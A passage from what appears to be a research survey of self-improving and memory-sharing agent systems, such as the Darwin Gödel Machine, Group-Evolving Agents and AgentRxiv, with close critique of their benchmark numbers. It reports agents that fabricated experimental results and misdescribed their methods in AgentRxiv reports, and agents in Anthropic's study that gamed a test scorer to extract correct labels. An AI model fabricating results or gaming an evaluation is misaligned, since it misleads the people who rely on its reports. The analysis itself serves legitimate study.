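The orchestrator's memory mattered more than the workers' memory in both teams, and with the weaker workers it accounted for almost all of the gain. In one task, the user wanted the earliest email. The team without memory read one email and stopped, while the team with memory read them all and compared their dates. The mistake was in the plan, so knowing how to open an email wouldn't have prevented it. The weaker workers gained about 5 points from their own memory when the harness retrieved records that matched each step instead of records from similar whole tasks.

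Weaker models gained about as many points from memory as stronger ones. A team running only GPT-4o-mini rose from 24.8% to 38.2%. With memory, the team with GPT-4o-mini workers scored 2 points higher than the all-GPT-4o team did without it, but that difference is too small to be sure of. The format of the memories mattered more for weaker models. Replacing LEGOMem's shorter records with whole trajectories, an approach based on Synapse, lowered the GPT-4o team's score only slightly but lowered the GPT-4o-mini team's by 6 points.

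All three teams used records of GPT-4o's successes, so the weaker teams were drawing on a stronger team's experience. It is unclear how much they would have gained from their own, fewer successes. The records also stayed fixed during the test, so the experiment measures a one-time improvement and can't show whether gains accumulate.

### When every agent reads the same memory

LEGOMem gives the orchestrator and the workers different records, but many systems give every agent the same ones. In *LatentMem*, Fu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that identical records make agents neglect their roles and repeat each other's errors. Suppose an agent that writes code and an agent that tests it both read a past program that fails on empty input. The first may copy the mistake, and the second may not think to check for it.

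LatentMem stores raw trajectories and adapts them to each agent's role. For a new task, software retrieves the most similar trajectory. A separate model, the composer, reads it with a description of the agent's role and produces eight vectors, which are lists of numbers like those the backbone uses internally to represent words. The harness adds these vectors to the agent's input, so the writer and the tester receive different vectors from the same trajectory. To train the composer, Fu and colleagues had a team of agents attempt each question several times and adjusted the composer to favour what had led to above-average attempts, while keeping the backbone's weights fixed.

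LatentMem raised the average score of the small model Qwen3-4B on six benchmarks from 53.6 to 62.8 in AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents. The best text memory reached 56.1. Without role descriptions, the composer gave all agents identical memory, and scores on a programming benchmark fell by 2.3 points in AutoGen and 6.5 in MacNet, a framework with a more complex team. LatentMem's total gain on that benchmark was about 8.5 points in each framework, so tailoring memory to each role accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain in AutoGen and three-quarters in MacNet.

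Training probably explains much of the rest. In AutoGen, the average gain was 11.4 points on the four benchmarks used to train the composer and 4.5 on the other two. The text memories had no such training. But LatentMem also scored 2.6 to 11.7 points higher than a method that used the same amount of computation to train the agents themselves.

The system also benefited from experience gathered during the test. When Fu and colleagues stopped adding new trajectories, scores fell by 3.6 points on programming in MacNet and by 7.6 on a planning benchmark. Like the adapters in Continual-ARC, the composer works only with the model it was trained for. People can't read the vectors, although they can still read the trajectories used to produce them.

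### Changing the team along with its procedures

So far, the team's structure has stayed the same while its memory grew. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillMAS*, let both change. After each round of tasks, the system updates an estimate Q of how useful each procedure is for each type of task:

Q ← Q + (R − Q)/(1 + N)

where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and N is the number of earlier updates. Q is therefore the procedure's success rate so far. A procedure counts only if the trajectory shows that an agent used it, which is stricter than counting every procedure in the prompt. The system keeps a similar estimate for each working agent. It then repairs, adds or removes procedures. If failures persist because one agent has too many kinds of work, it can make one change to the team, such as adding a specialist. (The similarly named *Skill-MAS* (2026) is a different system, which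 improves the orchestrator's knowledge of how to design a team.)

On ALFWorld's household tasks, the team grew from two working agents to four, and its procedures increased from 5 to 13. Half of the improvement came from tasks that involve examining an object, where a specialist in searching helped. Pan and colleagues then combined old and new parts. The table shows how many of 134 tasks each combination solved.

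| | Original procedures | Final procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 102 | 92 |
| Final team | 67 | 126 |

Each change did harm on its own, but together they added 24 successes. The final procedures presumably overloaded the original agents, while the final specialists lacked the instructions their roles required. This is strong evidence that the parts depend on each other, but not of compounding. The dependence also limits inheritance. EpiCon's lessons were useful in another harness, but a team that inherits specialised procedures may need the matching specialists too.

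The results by round don't show compounding either. On the 70 household tasks used for adaptation, successes went from 54 to 61, 62, 63, 62 and 66, so more than half of the gain came in the first round. The last scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for acceleration. On 100 command-line tasks, successes rose from 62 to 65, 75 and 78, then fell to 75. On customer service tasks for a simulated shop, a single agent improved from 43 to 51 of 74, but when a second agent was added, the total fell to 32. Each request combines the customer's identity, orders and payments, so dividing the work made it easier to lose track of something.

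The 70 household tasks were also part of the 134 used for the final score. The command-line tasks are a better sign of how well the procedures transfer. The best version solved 78 of the 100 tasks it had adapted to but only 63 of the next 100, about the same as the 62 the system solved at the start, although the new tasks may have been harder. Pan and colleagues don't report full costs.

The most dramatic figures for a team with memory come from *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cognizant's account of its own system. The agents ran a simulated amusement park for seven episodes of 100 days. Their reward rose from 12,121 to 483,019, with a fall from 331,642 to 195,812 in the sixth episode. Cognizant reports one series of episodes and no control without memory. The reward has no upper limit, and the agents reinvest the park's profits, so small improvements in early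 decisions can have a large effect by the end of an episode. If the park's money grew at a steady rate, about 4% more growth per day would multiply the final sum by 40.

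## Agents that rewrite their own code as a group: Group-Evolving Agents

SkillMAS could change a team's members and procedures, but its agents did not edit their harness, the code people had written to run them. A coding agent can edit its harness because a harness is ordinary software. If the new version is a better programmer than the old one, it may also be better at writing the next version, and the gains would then compound. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM, 2025), each agent rewrites its own harness without help from the others. In Group-Evolving Agents (GEA, February 2026), agents share their patches, logs and results before each writes its next version.

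### Isolated branches in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. No practical agent can supply such a proof, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) relies on programming tests instead.

DGM starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. In each iteration, DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, such as a tool that replaces a few lines instead of the whole file. The parent then makes this change to a copy of its own code. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it joins the archive. Promising children attempt 50 more tasks,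 and on SWE-bench Verified the best attempt 200 in total.

The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to be the next parent. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance. This matters because the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent passed through two versions that scored worse than their parents.

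After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with o3-mini solving the tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of DGM with one part changed. The table gives the best scores, using a 50-task subset of Polyglot.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
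|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Of the experiments described so far, the one in which the starting agent makes every edit is the closest to a direct test of compounding. Children still inherit their parents' code, so improvements accumulate, but the editor never gets better. With this fixed editor, the score rose by 19 points on SWE-bench Verified and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 when improved agents did the editing. Improved agents also produced working children more often (51.3% of the time, against 32.5%). Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the fixed editor's 28.0% is well outside the usual variation.

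Earlier gains therefore probably made later ones easier to obtain. The gains did not necessarily get larger, though, because the easy improvements may run out faster than the editor improves. Progress would then slow down, but less than it would with a fixed editor.

People wrote the instructions for the diagnosis and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents cannot change these parts of the improvement process. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an extension of DGM in which agents can also edit the procedure that produces their future changes.

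### How the agents in GEA pool experience

If one branch of DGM invents a good editing tool, only that agent's descendants inherit it, and other branches have to invent it again. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group-Evolving Agents* (GEA) that this isolation wastes much of what the agents discover. Software can copy a tool from any agent to any other, so agents don't have to inherit from a single parent. GEA's agents exchange working code together with the records that prompted it, whereas EpiCon's agents exchanged lessons in text.

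GEA uses one algorithm to choose the parents and another to produce their children. To choose parents, it represents each agent as a list of ones and zeros that records which test tasks the agent solved. The distance between two agents is the cosine distance between their lists, which for ones and zeros comes to

distance = 1 − (tasks both solve) / √(tasks A solves × tasks B solves)

If two agents each solve 25 tasks and have 21 of them in common, the distance is 1 − 21/25 = 0.16. An agent's novelty is its mean distance to the four nearest agents in the archive. The software then ranks all agents by

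score = performance × √novelty

and makes the top two the parents. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20. Another that solves 45% and has a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, so GEA prefers it. An agent that solves nothing scores zero however unusual it is, and so does one that solves exactly the same tasks as its four nearest neighbors.

Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a mild bias because the score uses its square root, but its influence depends on how much the agents differ. If all the leading agents solve between 50% and 60% of tasks, performance can change the score by at most a fifth. Novelties between 0.10 and 0.30 would change it by up to 73%, so novelty would decide most of the choices. Selection is also deterministic, so a low-ranked agent is selected only if the archive changes. This can happen because an agent's children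 tend to solve the same tasks as their parent, which lowers the parent's novelty.

To produce the children, GEA pools a record from each of the two parents. Each record contains all the patches that were applied to create the parent, its attempted solution to one randomly chosen task that it failed, the log of that attempt, and the test outcome. For each parent, o1 reads the whole pool and writes directions for improving that parent's tools, workflow or prompts. The parent's coding model turns the directions into a patch for its own harness. GEA then tests the patched version and adds it to the archive if it runs and can do basic coding.

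Suppose one parent can edit single lines but never runs a project's tests, while the other runs the tests but still overwrites whole files. In GEA, each sees the other's patches and can add the ability it lacks. In DGM, each branch would have to develop the missing tool from its own failures. But sharing also makes the two children in GEA more alike than their parents were. If all agents kept copying from each other, they would become nearly identical and have little left to exchange. The novelty term counters this by favoring agents that solve different tasks.

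### The matched comparison

Weng and colleagues reran DGM with newer models to compare it with GEA. GEA produces two agents per iteration and DGM produces one, so they gave DGM twice as many iterations. Each method produced 60 agents for SWE-bench Verified and 40 for Polyglot.

| | DGM | GEA |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Third-best agent | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| Fifth-best agent | 45.0% | 58.3% |
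| Best agent, Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Useful tools in the best SWE-bench agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent | 9 | 17 |

GEA's fifth-best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored higher than DGM's best, so GEA's lead doesn't depend on one exceptional agent. Weng and colleagues point out that GEA nearly matched OpenHands, a human-designed harness that scored 71.8% with GPT-5. But GEA used Claude models, so the comparison gives little evidence about the harnesses themselves.

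GEA and DGM each cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench Verified and $1,500 on Polyglot, nearly all of it for testing agents. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $120 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so testing 40 agents with Haiku and 20 with Sonnet costs about $12,200. Because both methods test the same number of agents, sharing added almost nothing to GEA's cost.

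The headline scores on SWE-bench Verified apparently come from different sets of tasks. The 56.7% score fits 34 successes out of 60 tasks, but no whole number out of the benchmark's full 500. GEA's 71.0% fits 355 out of 500, but no whole number out of 60. Some of GEA's 14.3-point lead may therefore come from differences in task difficulty. However, the scores of both systems' third-best and fifth-best agents all fit 60 tasks, and GEA leads there by 15.0 and 13.3 points, so its advantage probably isn't just a result of the different task sets.

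Both Polyglot scores are consistent with a set of 60 tasks, including the 10 that guided the agents' edits, and the agents may have become especially good at those 10. GEA's best agent must have solved at least 43 of the other 50 tasks (86%), even if it solved all 10. DGM's best agent solved at most 41 of the 50 (82%), and only if it solved none of the 10. GEA therefore also leads on tasks that didn't guide the edits, although its lead there could be much smaller than 20 points.

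Weng and colleagues report no repeated runs of either method. A lucky early edit can help every later agent in a run, so testing the final agent on many tasks doesn't make up for doing only one run. A score near 60% on 60 tasks also has a standard error of about 6 points. Choosing the best of 60 agents on such a test tends to pick one both good and lucky, which inflates the scores of both methods.

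Group-Evolving Agents also tests only one group size, two parents, so an agent sees one other agent's record at a time. The results can't show whether four or ten parents would do better, or whether the extra logs would only fill the context window.

### Inherited tools and injected bugs

To explain GEA's lead over DGM, Weng and colleagues traced nine tools that had improved the agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified. GEA's best agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. DGM's best agent had five. Other DGM agents had discovered the remaining four, one of them by iteration 9, but in branches that didn't lead to the best agent.

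This fits the argument about isolation well, but it doesn't establish that the missing tools caused the lower score. Adding the four tools to DGM's best agent and running it again would test this. If its score rose from 56.7% to nearly 70%, inheritance would explain the difference. If the score hardly moved, GEA's advantage would have to come from something else, such as better versions of the tools both agents had.

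The number of ancestors is weaker evidence, because a GEA agent draws on two agents at every step, while a DGM agent has only one parent and so a single line of ancestors. GEA's best agent took eight iterations to reach 71.0%, so it could have collected about 16 ancestors even if the second parent at each step had contributed nothing useful.

The evolved harnesses also work with other backbones. GEA's best agent beat its starting agent on both benchmarks with every GPT and Claude model tested. This makes sense because the patches that raised scores mostly changed tools and workflow and were not tailored to one model. DGM's harnesses transferred less evenly. The one evolved on SWE-bench Verified raised o3-mini's score on that benchmark from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, the evolved harness raised the scores of two Claude models by only 1.3 and 1.2 points, about three of the 225 tasks for each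 model.

In another experiment, Weng and colleagues put bugs into an agent's harness and counted the iterations until the agents had repaired it. GEA needed 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2 iterations in five trials, an average of 1.4. DGM needed 5, 4, 5, 6 and 5, an average of 5. But in GEA the faulty agent had a healthy partner from the same parent group. The partner's patches and logs showed what working code looked like. The faulty agent in DGM had only its own records.

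The trials therefore show, as expected, that a working relative helps an agent repair itself. They don't show that GEA is better at finding bugs. Testing that would require giving both agents in the GEA group the same bug, or letting the DGM agent see a working relative's records. A GEA iteration also produces two agents, so 1.4 iterations correspond to 2.8 new agents, compared with 5 for DGM. In normal use, neither method would have to repair the agent, because the archive keeps the version from before the bug.

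### Did the improvement speed up?

Weng and colleagues report that GEA pulled ahead of DGM mainly in the middle and later parts of the runs. They suggest that the archive by then held enough different discoveries for agents to combine, and that GEA gets better at improving itself as the archive becomes more diverse.

However, Weng and colleagues switched models partway through the runs of both methods. To save money, they used Haiku 4.5 for the first 40 agents on SWE-bench Verified and the stronger Sonnet 4.5 for the last 20. On Polyglot, they switched after 20 of the 40 agents. A stronger model writes better patches and also solves more tasks with the same harness, so scores would rise faster at that point even if the agents shared nothing.

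DGM's transfer tests indicate how large this effect can be. Zhang and colleagues took the harness that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without further edits. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The newer model did not improve the starting harness, which scored 20.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The comparison between GEA and DGM is still fair, because both used the same models for the same number of agents. But if GEA already had the better harness at the switch, Sonnet would have widened its lead, so the late acceleration can't be credited to sharing alone. Running the best agent from just before the switch on Sonnet, with no further edits, would have provided a control. At $370 for 60 tasks, this would have added about 3% to the cost of the experiment. Weng and colleagues' transfer tests cover only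 the starting agent and the best one.

Their list of the patches behind GEA's best SWE-bench agent points away from acceleration. It gives the increase in score for each patch.

| Patch | Increase in points |
|---|---|
| Debugging for a documentation tool | 10 |
| Changes to the core agent logic | 10 |
| Changes to how the agent tests its work | 22 |
| Tool for extracting snippets of code | 10 |
| Editing tools, version 1 | 1 |
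| Editing tools, version 2 | 5 |
| Editing tools, version 3 | 2 |

The version numbers suggest that the patches are listed in chronological order. If so, four early patches added 52 points and three later ones added 8. These gains total 60 points, but the score rose by only 51, so Weng and colleagues can't have measured them all on the same tasks. The drop from about 13 points per patch to under 3 is still large, and closeness to the maximum score wouldn't explain it alone, because an agent that solves 70% of tasks still has room to improve.

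### A rerun with one model throughout

In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) reran GEA in October 2026 without changing the model that solves tasks and edits harnesses. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Verified and the newer V4.1-Flash on Polyglot. Each run lasted ten generations with two children per generation. GEA raised the score from 52.0% to 68.9% on 200 SWE-bench tasks and from 65.1% to 90.8% on all of Polyglot.

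This confirms that GEA improves agents when the model stays fixed. The gains of 17 and 26 points are much smaller than the roughly 50 points that Weng and colleagues reported on each benchmark, partly because the starting agents were stronger and the runs were shorter. The change of model in the original runs may also explain some of the difference.

The rerun also helps show whether GEA's lead over DGM was luck. Yan and colleagues ran GEA twice on SWE-bench Verified and three times on Polyglot. The best agent's score on the 60 tasks used for evolution had a standard deviation between runs of 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.2 on Polyglot. If runs with Claude models vary about as much, chance is unlikely to explain leads of 14 and 20 points. But Yan and colleagues didn't rerun DGM, so the size of those leads still depends on one run of each method.

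GEA's chosen agent seems to have overfit only slightly to Polyglot. It averaged 92.0% over five fresh attempts at the 60 tasks used for evolution. Its overall score was 90.8%, which implies about 90.4% on the other 165 tasks.

Progress showed no sign of accelerating when Yan and colleagues ran GEA on Polyglot for twenty generations instead of ten. Its best score rose from 90.0% to 91.7%, or one more task out of 60. The best agent appeared at generation 13, and the last seven generations didn't improve on it. This is weak evidence against compounding because the score was already near the maximum, but the rerun showed no late surge like the one in the original runs.

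### Comparing agents instead of pooling their records

Yan and colleagues' own method, Population-Centered Evolution (PCE), changes what agents share. In GEA, the diagnosing model reads the records of two parents, whereas in PCE a model first compares how all the agents so far, including those that never became parents, handled one task. It writes a short summary that gives a count of the outcomes, a possible explanation for the differences, and the harness files that may be responsible. The diagnosing model checks this explanation against one parent's code and logs before proposing a change.

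Records from 17 agents on one SWE-bench task showed that six had solved it, ten had submitted an empty patch, and one had changed only the tests. Some agents had earlier gained more retries, but these hadn't reliably prevented empty patches. Comparing the records led the diagnosing model to the code that ends an attempt, where it found that an agent could finish without checking whether it had written anything. With only one parent's log, the failure might have seemed like chance. The child received such a check and a limited number of chances to repair an empty patch.

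PCE scored 72.1% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.2 points above GEA, and 96.7% on Polyglot, 5.9 points above GEA. It used 36% fewer tokens than GEA on SWE-bench Verified and 59% fewer on Polyglot, mainly because its agents' attempts became shorter. On both benchmarks, the top agent from PCE's worst run outperformed the top agent from GEA's best run.

Another experiment on Polyglot tested what kind of sharing matters. Yan and colleagues gave the diagnosing model a separate summary of every agent's attempt, without a comparison between them. The extra material made little difference by itself. The versions without a comparison, including GEA, ended with best scores of 90.0% to 93.3%, whereas all the versions with one reached 98.3% to 100%. A model may miss a pattern across 17 summaries when it also has to plan a repair, and a program that counts the outcomes does part of the comparison for it.

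The versions with a comparison had already reached 95.0% to 98.3% by the second generation. This looks like a one-off gain, but so few tasks were left to solve that any further gains would have been hard to see.

Yan and colleagues found that, on both benchmarks, the share of tasks solved by at least one agent in a GEA population was on average 14 percentage points higher than the share solved by the best single agent. They take this gap as a sign that useful abilities remain scattered across the population. On Polyglot, much of the gap is probably luck. GEA's best agent averaged 92.0% over five runs, but it solved each of the 60 tasks at least once. Twenty agents with identical abilities would also have solved more tasks between them than any one of them did in a single attempt.

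### Learning from another branch's attempt

A GEA parent reads about two failed tasks and a DGM parent about one, so GEA's advantage might come from the extra failure rather than from sharing between agents. An experiment from August 2026 partly separates these explanations. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to DGM. HGM chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, but its agents still learn from one failed attempt at a time.

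*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two further kinds of edit. In the first, the model compares the same agent's attempts at two tasks. In the second, it compares attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches. If only one succeeded, the failing agent adapts the successful agent's approach for its own code. All versions started at 50.8% on a 60-task subset of Polyglot, used the same small open model throughout, and had the same budget of 200 task evaluations.

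| Evidence available for edits | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One failed attempt (HGM) | 77.9% |
| One failed attempt, or one agent's attempts at two tasks | 74.6% |
| One failed attempt, or two branches' attempts at one task | 79.7% |
| All three (Mendel Gödel Machine) | 93.2% |

Removing the comparison between branches lowered the score from 93.2% to 74.6%, or by about eleven tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that this comparison is the more important of their two additions. But with that addition alone, the system scored just 1.8 points more than HGM, and with only the comparison across two tasks, it scored 3.3 points less. Nearly all of the improvement appeared only when both were present. They may complement each other, as the new procedures and the new specialists did in SkillMAS. The full version may also have scored well by chance, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could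 run only a few repetitions.

The result counts against the idea that GEA benefits merely from a second failure, because a second task from the same agent didn't help on its own. How much a second agent helps is less clear, since the Mendel Gödel Machine beat HGM on SWE-bench Verified by 78.3% to 73.3%, or three tasks out of 60. The starting agent had scored 68.3% with the small open model, close to the 71.0% that GEA reached after 60 agents with Claude models, so the choice of starting harness and backbone can matter as much as the whole evolutionary process.

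### SWE-bench Verified loses its standing

The month GEA appeared, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts remove flawed tasks from an older set. In a new audit, engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all 138 of which the o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

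They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. In some, the hidden tests accept only one way of writing the solution. One test requires a function name, "get_annotation", that the task description never mentions. Other tests check for features that the description doesn't ask for. An agent that does exactly what it was told will fail such tasks. If all the flawed tasks are practically impossible, the highest score an agent can get without cheating is about 84%.

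OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original bug fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. A model that remembers the original fix can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible.

These findings cast more doubt on GEA's 71.0% score than on its lead over DGM. Both methods used the same models and faced the same kinds of flawed tests, so neither had an obvious advantage. But some of the 71.0% may reflect fixes the models remembered. If Sonnet 4.5 remembered more of them than Haiku 4.5, this would also have contributed to the late rise in scores.

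Over 80 iterations of evolution, a harness in DGM could also adapt to patterns in SWE-bench's tests, because the model that diagnosed a failure could read the hidden tests for that task. The model was told to propose only general improvements, but that instruction didn't rule this out. Liu and colleagues avoided the risk by keeping the hidden tests and their results from the agents.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI has since audited it too. Liu and colleagues used a small part of SWE-bench Pro to test whether a harness evolved on Polyglot also works on other benchmarks. The starting agent solved 16.7% of the tasks, HGM's harness 13.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's 26.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, the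 scores were 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0%, in the same order. HGM had gained 27 points on Polyglot, but almost none of that gain carried over to either benchmark.

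## Agents that build on one another's research: AgentRxiv and its successors

GEA's agents exchanged patches and logs, which are most useful to an agent with similar code. Scientists mostly exchange findings, which people with quite different tools can test and extend. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) gave automated laboratories a way to do this through an archive where teams of agents post reports on their experiments and search for other teams' reports, much as scientists share papers on preprint servers before peer review.

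### Forty papers on one benchmark

Each laboratory runs a system called Agent Laboratory. One agent searches for relevant papers and summarizes them. Others plan an experiment, write the code and revise it until it runs and scores well. They then write a report, and a model grades the drafts using the criteria of a machine-learning conference. AgentRxiv makes the finished report available immediately, and other laboratories find it through a search that ranks reports by similarity in meaning.

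People set only the goal of using better prompting to raise accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3-mini did the research, and the weaker GPT-4o mini answered the problems. Before writing each new paper, the agents read five reports from AgentRxiv and five papers by human researchers.

| Set-up | Papers | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini without any technique | none | 70.2% |
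| One laboratory that can't read earlier reports | 40 | 73.8% |
| One laboratory with the archive | 40 | 78.2% |
| Three more runs of one laboratory with the archive, average | 40 each | 77.4% |
| Three laboratories sharing the archive | 120 | 79.8% |

The laboratory with the archive reached a best score of 76.2% after 23 papers and 78.2% by the end. Its gains slowed from 0.26 percentage points per paper over the first 23 papers to 0.12 after that. Best scores tend to level off even when the quality of the attempts stays the same, because each new record is harder to beat.

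The laboratories also chose their best technique on the same 500 problems that they report, so some of the 8-point rise is luck. The run without earlier reports is a useful comparison because it had the same chance of picking a technique that scored well by luck. It made little progress after about ten papers and ended 4.4 points (22 problems) lower. The three repeat runs with the archive also averaged 3.6 points more than the run without it, so there is fairly good evidence that the archive helped.

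It is less clear how the archive helps. A laboratory that can't read its own reports may keep testing the same idea, so the archive could help just by preventing repetition. The archive also doubled the number of papers that the agents read. Giving a laboratory only the titles and scores of its earlier reports would show whether the details mattered. Schmidgall and Moor do find signs that the agents built on earlier work, such as a second version of a technique called Meta-Mirror Prompting.

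The best technique, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, has the model follow several lines of reasoning and combines the answers according to its confidence in them. It also raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a medical exam from 74.9% to 81.6%, and on graduate-level science questions from 36.4% to 38.9%. But it uses more computation than the single-answer baseline that Schmidgall and Moor compare it with. They describe the better discoveries as mostly variations on existing methods, and plagiarism software found no copied text in the abstracts they checked.

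### Three laboratories at once

Three laboratories working in parallel and reading each other's reports reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single laboratory needed 23. The seven appears to be a count per laboratory. If so, the three wrote about 21 papers in total, and sharing saved time but hardly reduced the amount of work.

The single laboratory took 50.6 hours and cost $92. The three laboratories running in parallel cost $279.60 together, and the slowest took 64 hours. They sometimes ran overlapping experiments because none could read a report that another was still writing. Their best score was 1.6 points higher than the single laboratory's, at three times the cost. They averaged 78.7%, compared with 77.4% for the repeat runs of one laboratory. Testing whether parallel work is worth its cost would require letting a single laboratory write 120 papers for the same $280.

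### Results that no experiment produced

Some reports contained invented results. When code failed, the agent that repaired it sometimes replaced the central part of the method with a placeholder. In other cases the program printed realistic but randomly generated accuracies. Reading the output wasn't enough to catch this, so people checked both the code and the output before Schmidgall and Moor reported an accuracy.

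They suspect that grading drafts contributed, because a paper with a higher claimed score may get a better grade. A related problem arose when agents planned to vary a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. OpenAI doesn't allow this for o3-mini, so the setting caused an error. The agents removed it and then wrote the paper as if they had used it.

Human checks protect the published accuracies, but other laboratories can read a report as soon as it is in the archive, possibly before a person has checked it. A false claim there is like a guess saved as a fact in shared memory, except that a method section and a results table can make it look more credible. A paper costs about $2.30 to produce, so paying a person to check its code can easily cost more than the research.

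### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's agents share code and scores as well as written findings, and a separate program does the scoring. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. Anthropic treats the weak model as a stand-in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. The score is

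share of the gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they had more working hours and could invent methods. They could also submit predictions to the test scorer as often as they liked, and some exploited this by changing one prediction at a time to find the correct labels.

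The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues tried a third method with Anthropic's training system and Claude Sonnet 4, and it improved performance by half a point, which is small enough to be noise.

They compared three ways of sharing findings: a keyword search, a search service, and copying every finding into each agent's own workspace. Copying worked best. With local copies, an agent can come across a useful result that it wouldn't have known to look for. These tests were preliminary, and none included agents that shared nothing. Starting the nine agents in different research directions also helped, since agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas.

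Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested what happens when agents don't share their research, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their system tries to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Four agents first write a survey of published methods. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then repeatedly propose a training method, run it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and post the code and score to a forum with a leaderboard. Each attempt starts in a new session, in which the agent relies on a file of what it has already tried.

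On the sycophancy task, the complete system closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score. Without the forum, which let agents read each other's results, it closed 17.1%, about a quarter less, but each figure comes from one run. In a similar test of the literature survey, the system closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. The main sycophancy run reached 26%. If the complete system's three scores come from equivalent set-ups, it varies by about 6 points between runs, as much as the forum appeared to add. Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive, but it may be only noise.

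Chen and colleagues' human baseline consists of 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea that passed the check for lost abilities scored above zero, and one round of feedback might have fixed that. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

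Starting agents from the human ideas didn't improve their results. In one test, five agents started from five different ideas, but within about 20 methods their work was no more varied than that of teams that had started from one idea. Reading the same leaderboard may contribute to this loss of variety, though the experiment doesn't show that it does. GEA's novelty term was meant to prevent it.

### Replaying old searches in Dream-RSI

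Agents can learn from the forum which methods worked. The record of a search also shows which attempts wasted time, and *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from Google, uses that record to improve how agents search. Despite its name, it has little in common with Anthropic's dreaming, which rewrites notes.

A search forms a tree. Each node is one attempt at a problem, with its code and score, and each new attempt continues from an earlier one or starts a new branch. A short program, the exploration policy, controls which attempts continue, how many run at once and when the search stops. After a round of real searching, the system saves the tree. A model then writes three new versions of the policy and tests them, along with the current one, on all the trees saved so far.

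In a test, the policy chooses an attempt to continue, and the replay returns the result that followed in the original search, so testing requires no new agent runs or code evaluations. By the fifth round, testing four policies on five trees at five budget settings takes 100 replays. The policy with the best average score directs the next real search.

The score rewards a policy for finding good results early. In the simplest case, with one budget setting,

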